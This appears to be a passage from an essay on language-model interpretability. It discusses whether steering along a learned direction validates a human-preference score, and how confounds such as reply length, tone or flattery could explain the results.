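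One possible cause is that a difference of means combines several attributes. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) built a vector from the difference between medical answers and general ones, then asked a language model what steering had added to each reply. Its answers included immune signalling, scientific studies and the fuel consumption of heavy traffic. When the researchers split such vectors into components, the components had more consistent effects on average than the original vectors in seven of eight tests, though part of the improvement came from discarding unsuitable components. The average difference between preferred and rejected replies probably combines several attributes too.

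### Does successful steering validate a preference score?

Steering along a direction that represents reply length could lead blind raters to prefer the steered replies, with stronger steering having a larger effect and random directions having none. These results therefore don't establish that a direction measures preference.

In Chatbot Arena, a rule favouring the longer reply matched 57.1% of human choices. If steering only made every reply longer, and people chose the longer replies at that rate, the steered replies would win about 285 of 500 comparisons. If people chose at random, the steered replies would win at least that many in only about 1 in 1,000 experiments. Random directions would not lengthen the replies, and stronger steering might well lengthen them more. A direction that only lengthens replies would therefore pass every test, even though its score measures length.

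A fairer experiment would steer some replies along the preference direction and others along a length direction, using strengths that give both sets the same average length and similar fluency. New participants would then compare replies from the two sets. If they favoured the replies steered along the preference direction, length could not easily explain the result. The researcher would need similar comparisons for tone and confidence, and even then some other attribute could still be responsible.

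Steering still rules out directions the model never uses, which is the best reply to the length objection. A probe might predict human choices from an artifact of data collection or formatting that later layers don't use. Steering along that direction would do nothing, so a clear effect is evidence against this explanation. This matters to researchers who want to change the model's replies or understand how it produces preferred ones.

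A steering effect rules out only directions that later layers ignore completely. It could still come from a direction like (1, 1), where later layers use one component and ignore the other. A failed steering test also doesn't show that a score is invalid, because Sadeghi and Becker found that excellent probes can steer poorly.

Steering can also help a researcher find nuisances, which are attributes that change the preference score but not people's preference. People who don't know the experiment's purpose could describe how steered replies differ from unsteered ones. If they often mention confidence or flattery, the researcher can edit those attributes in ordinary replies and compare the effect on the score with the effect on people's preference.
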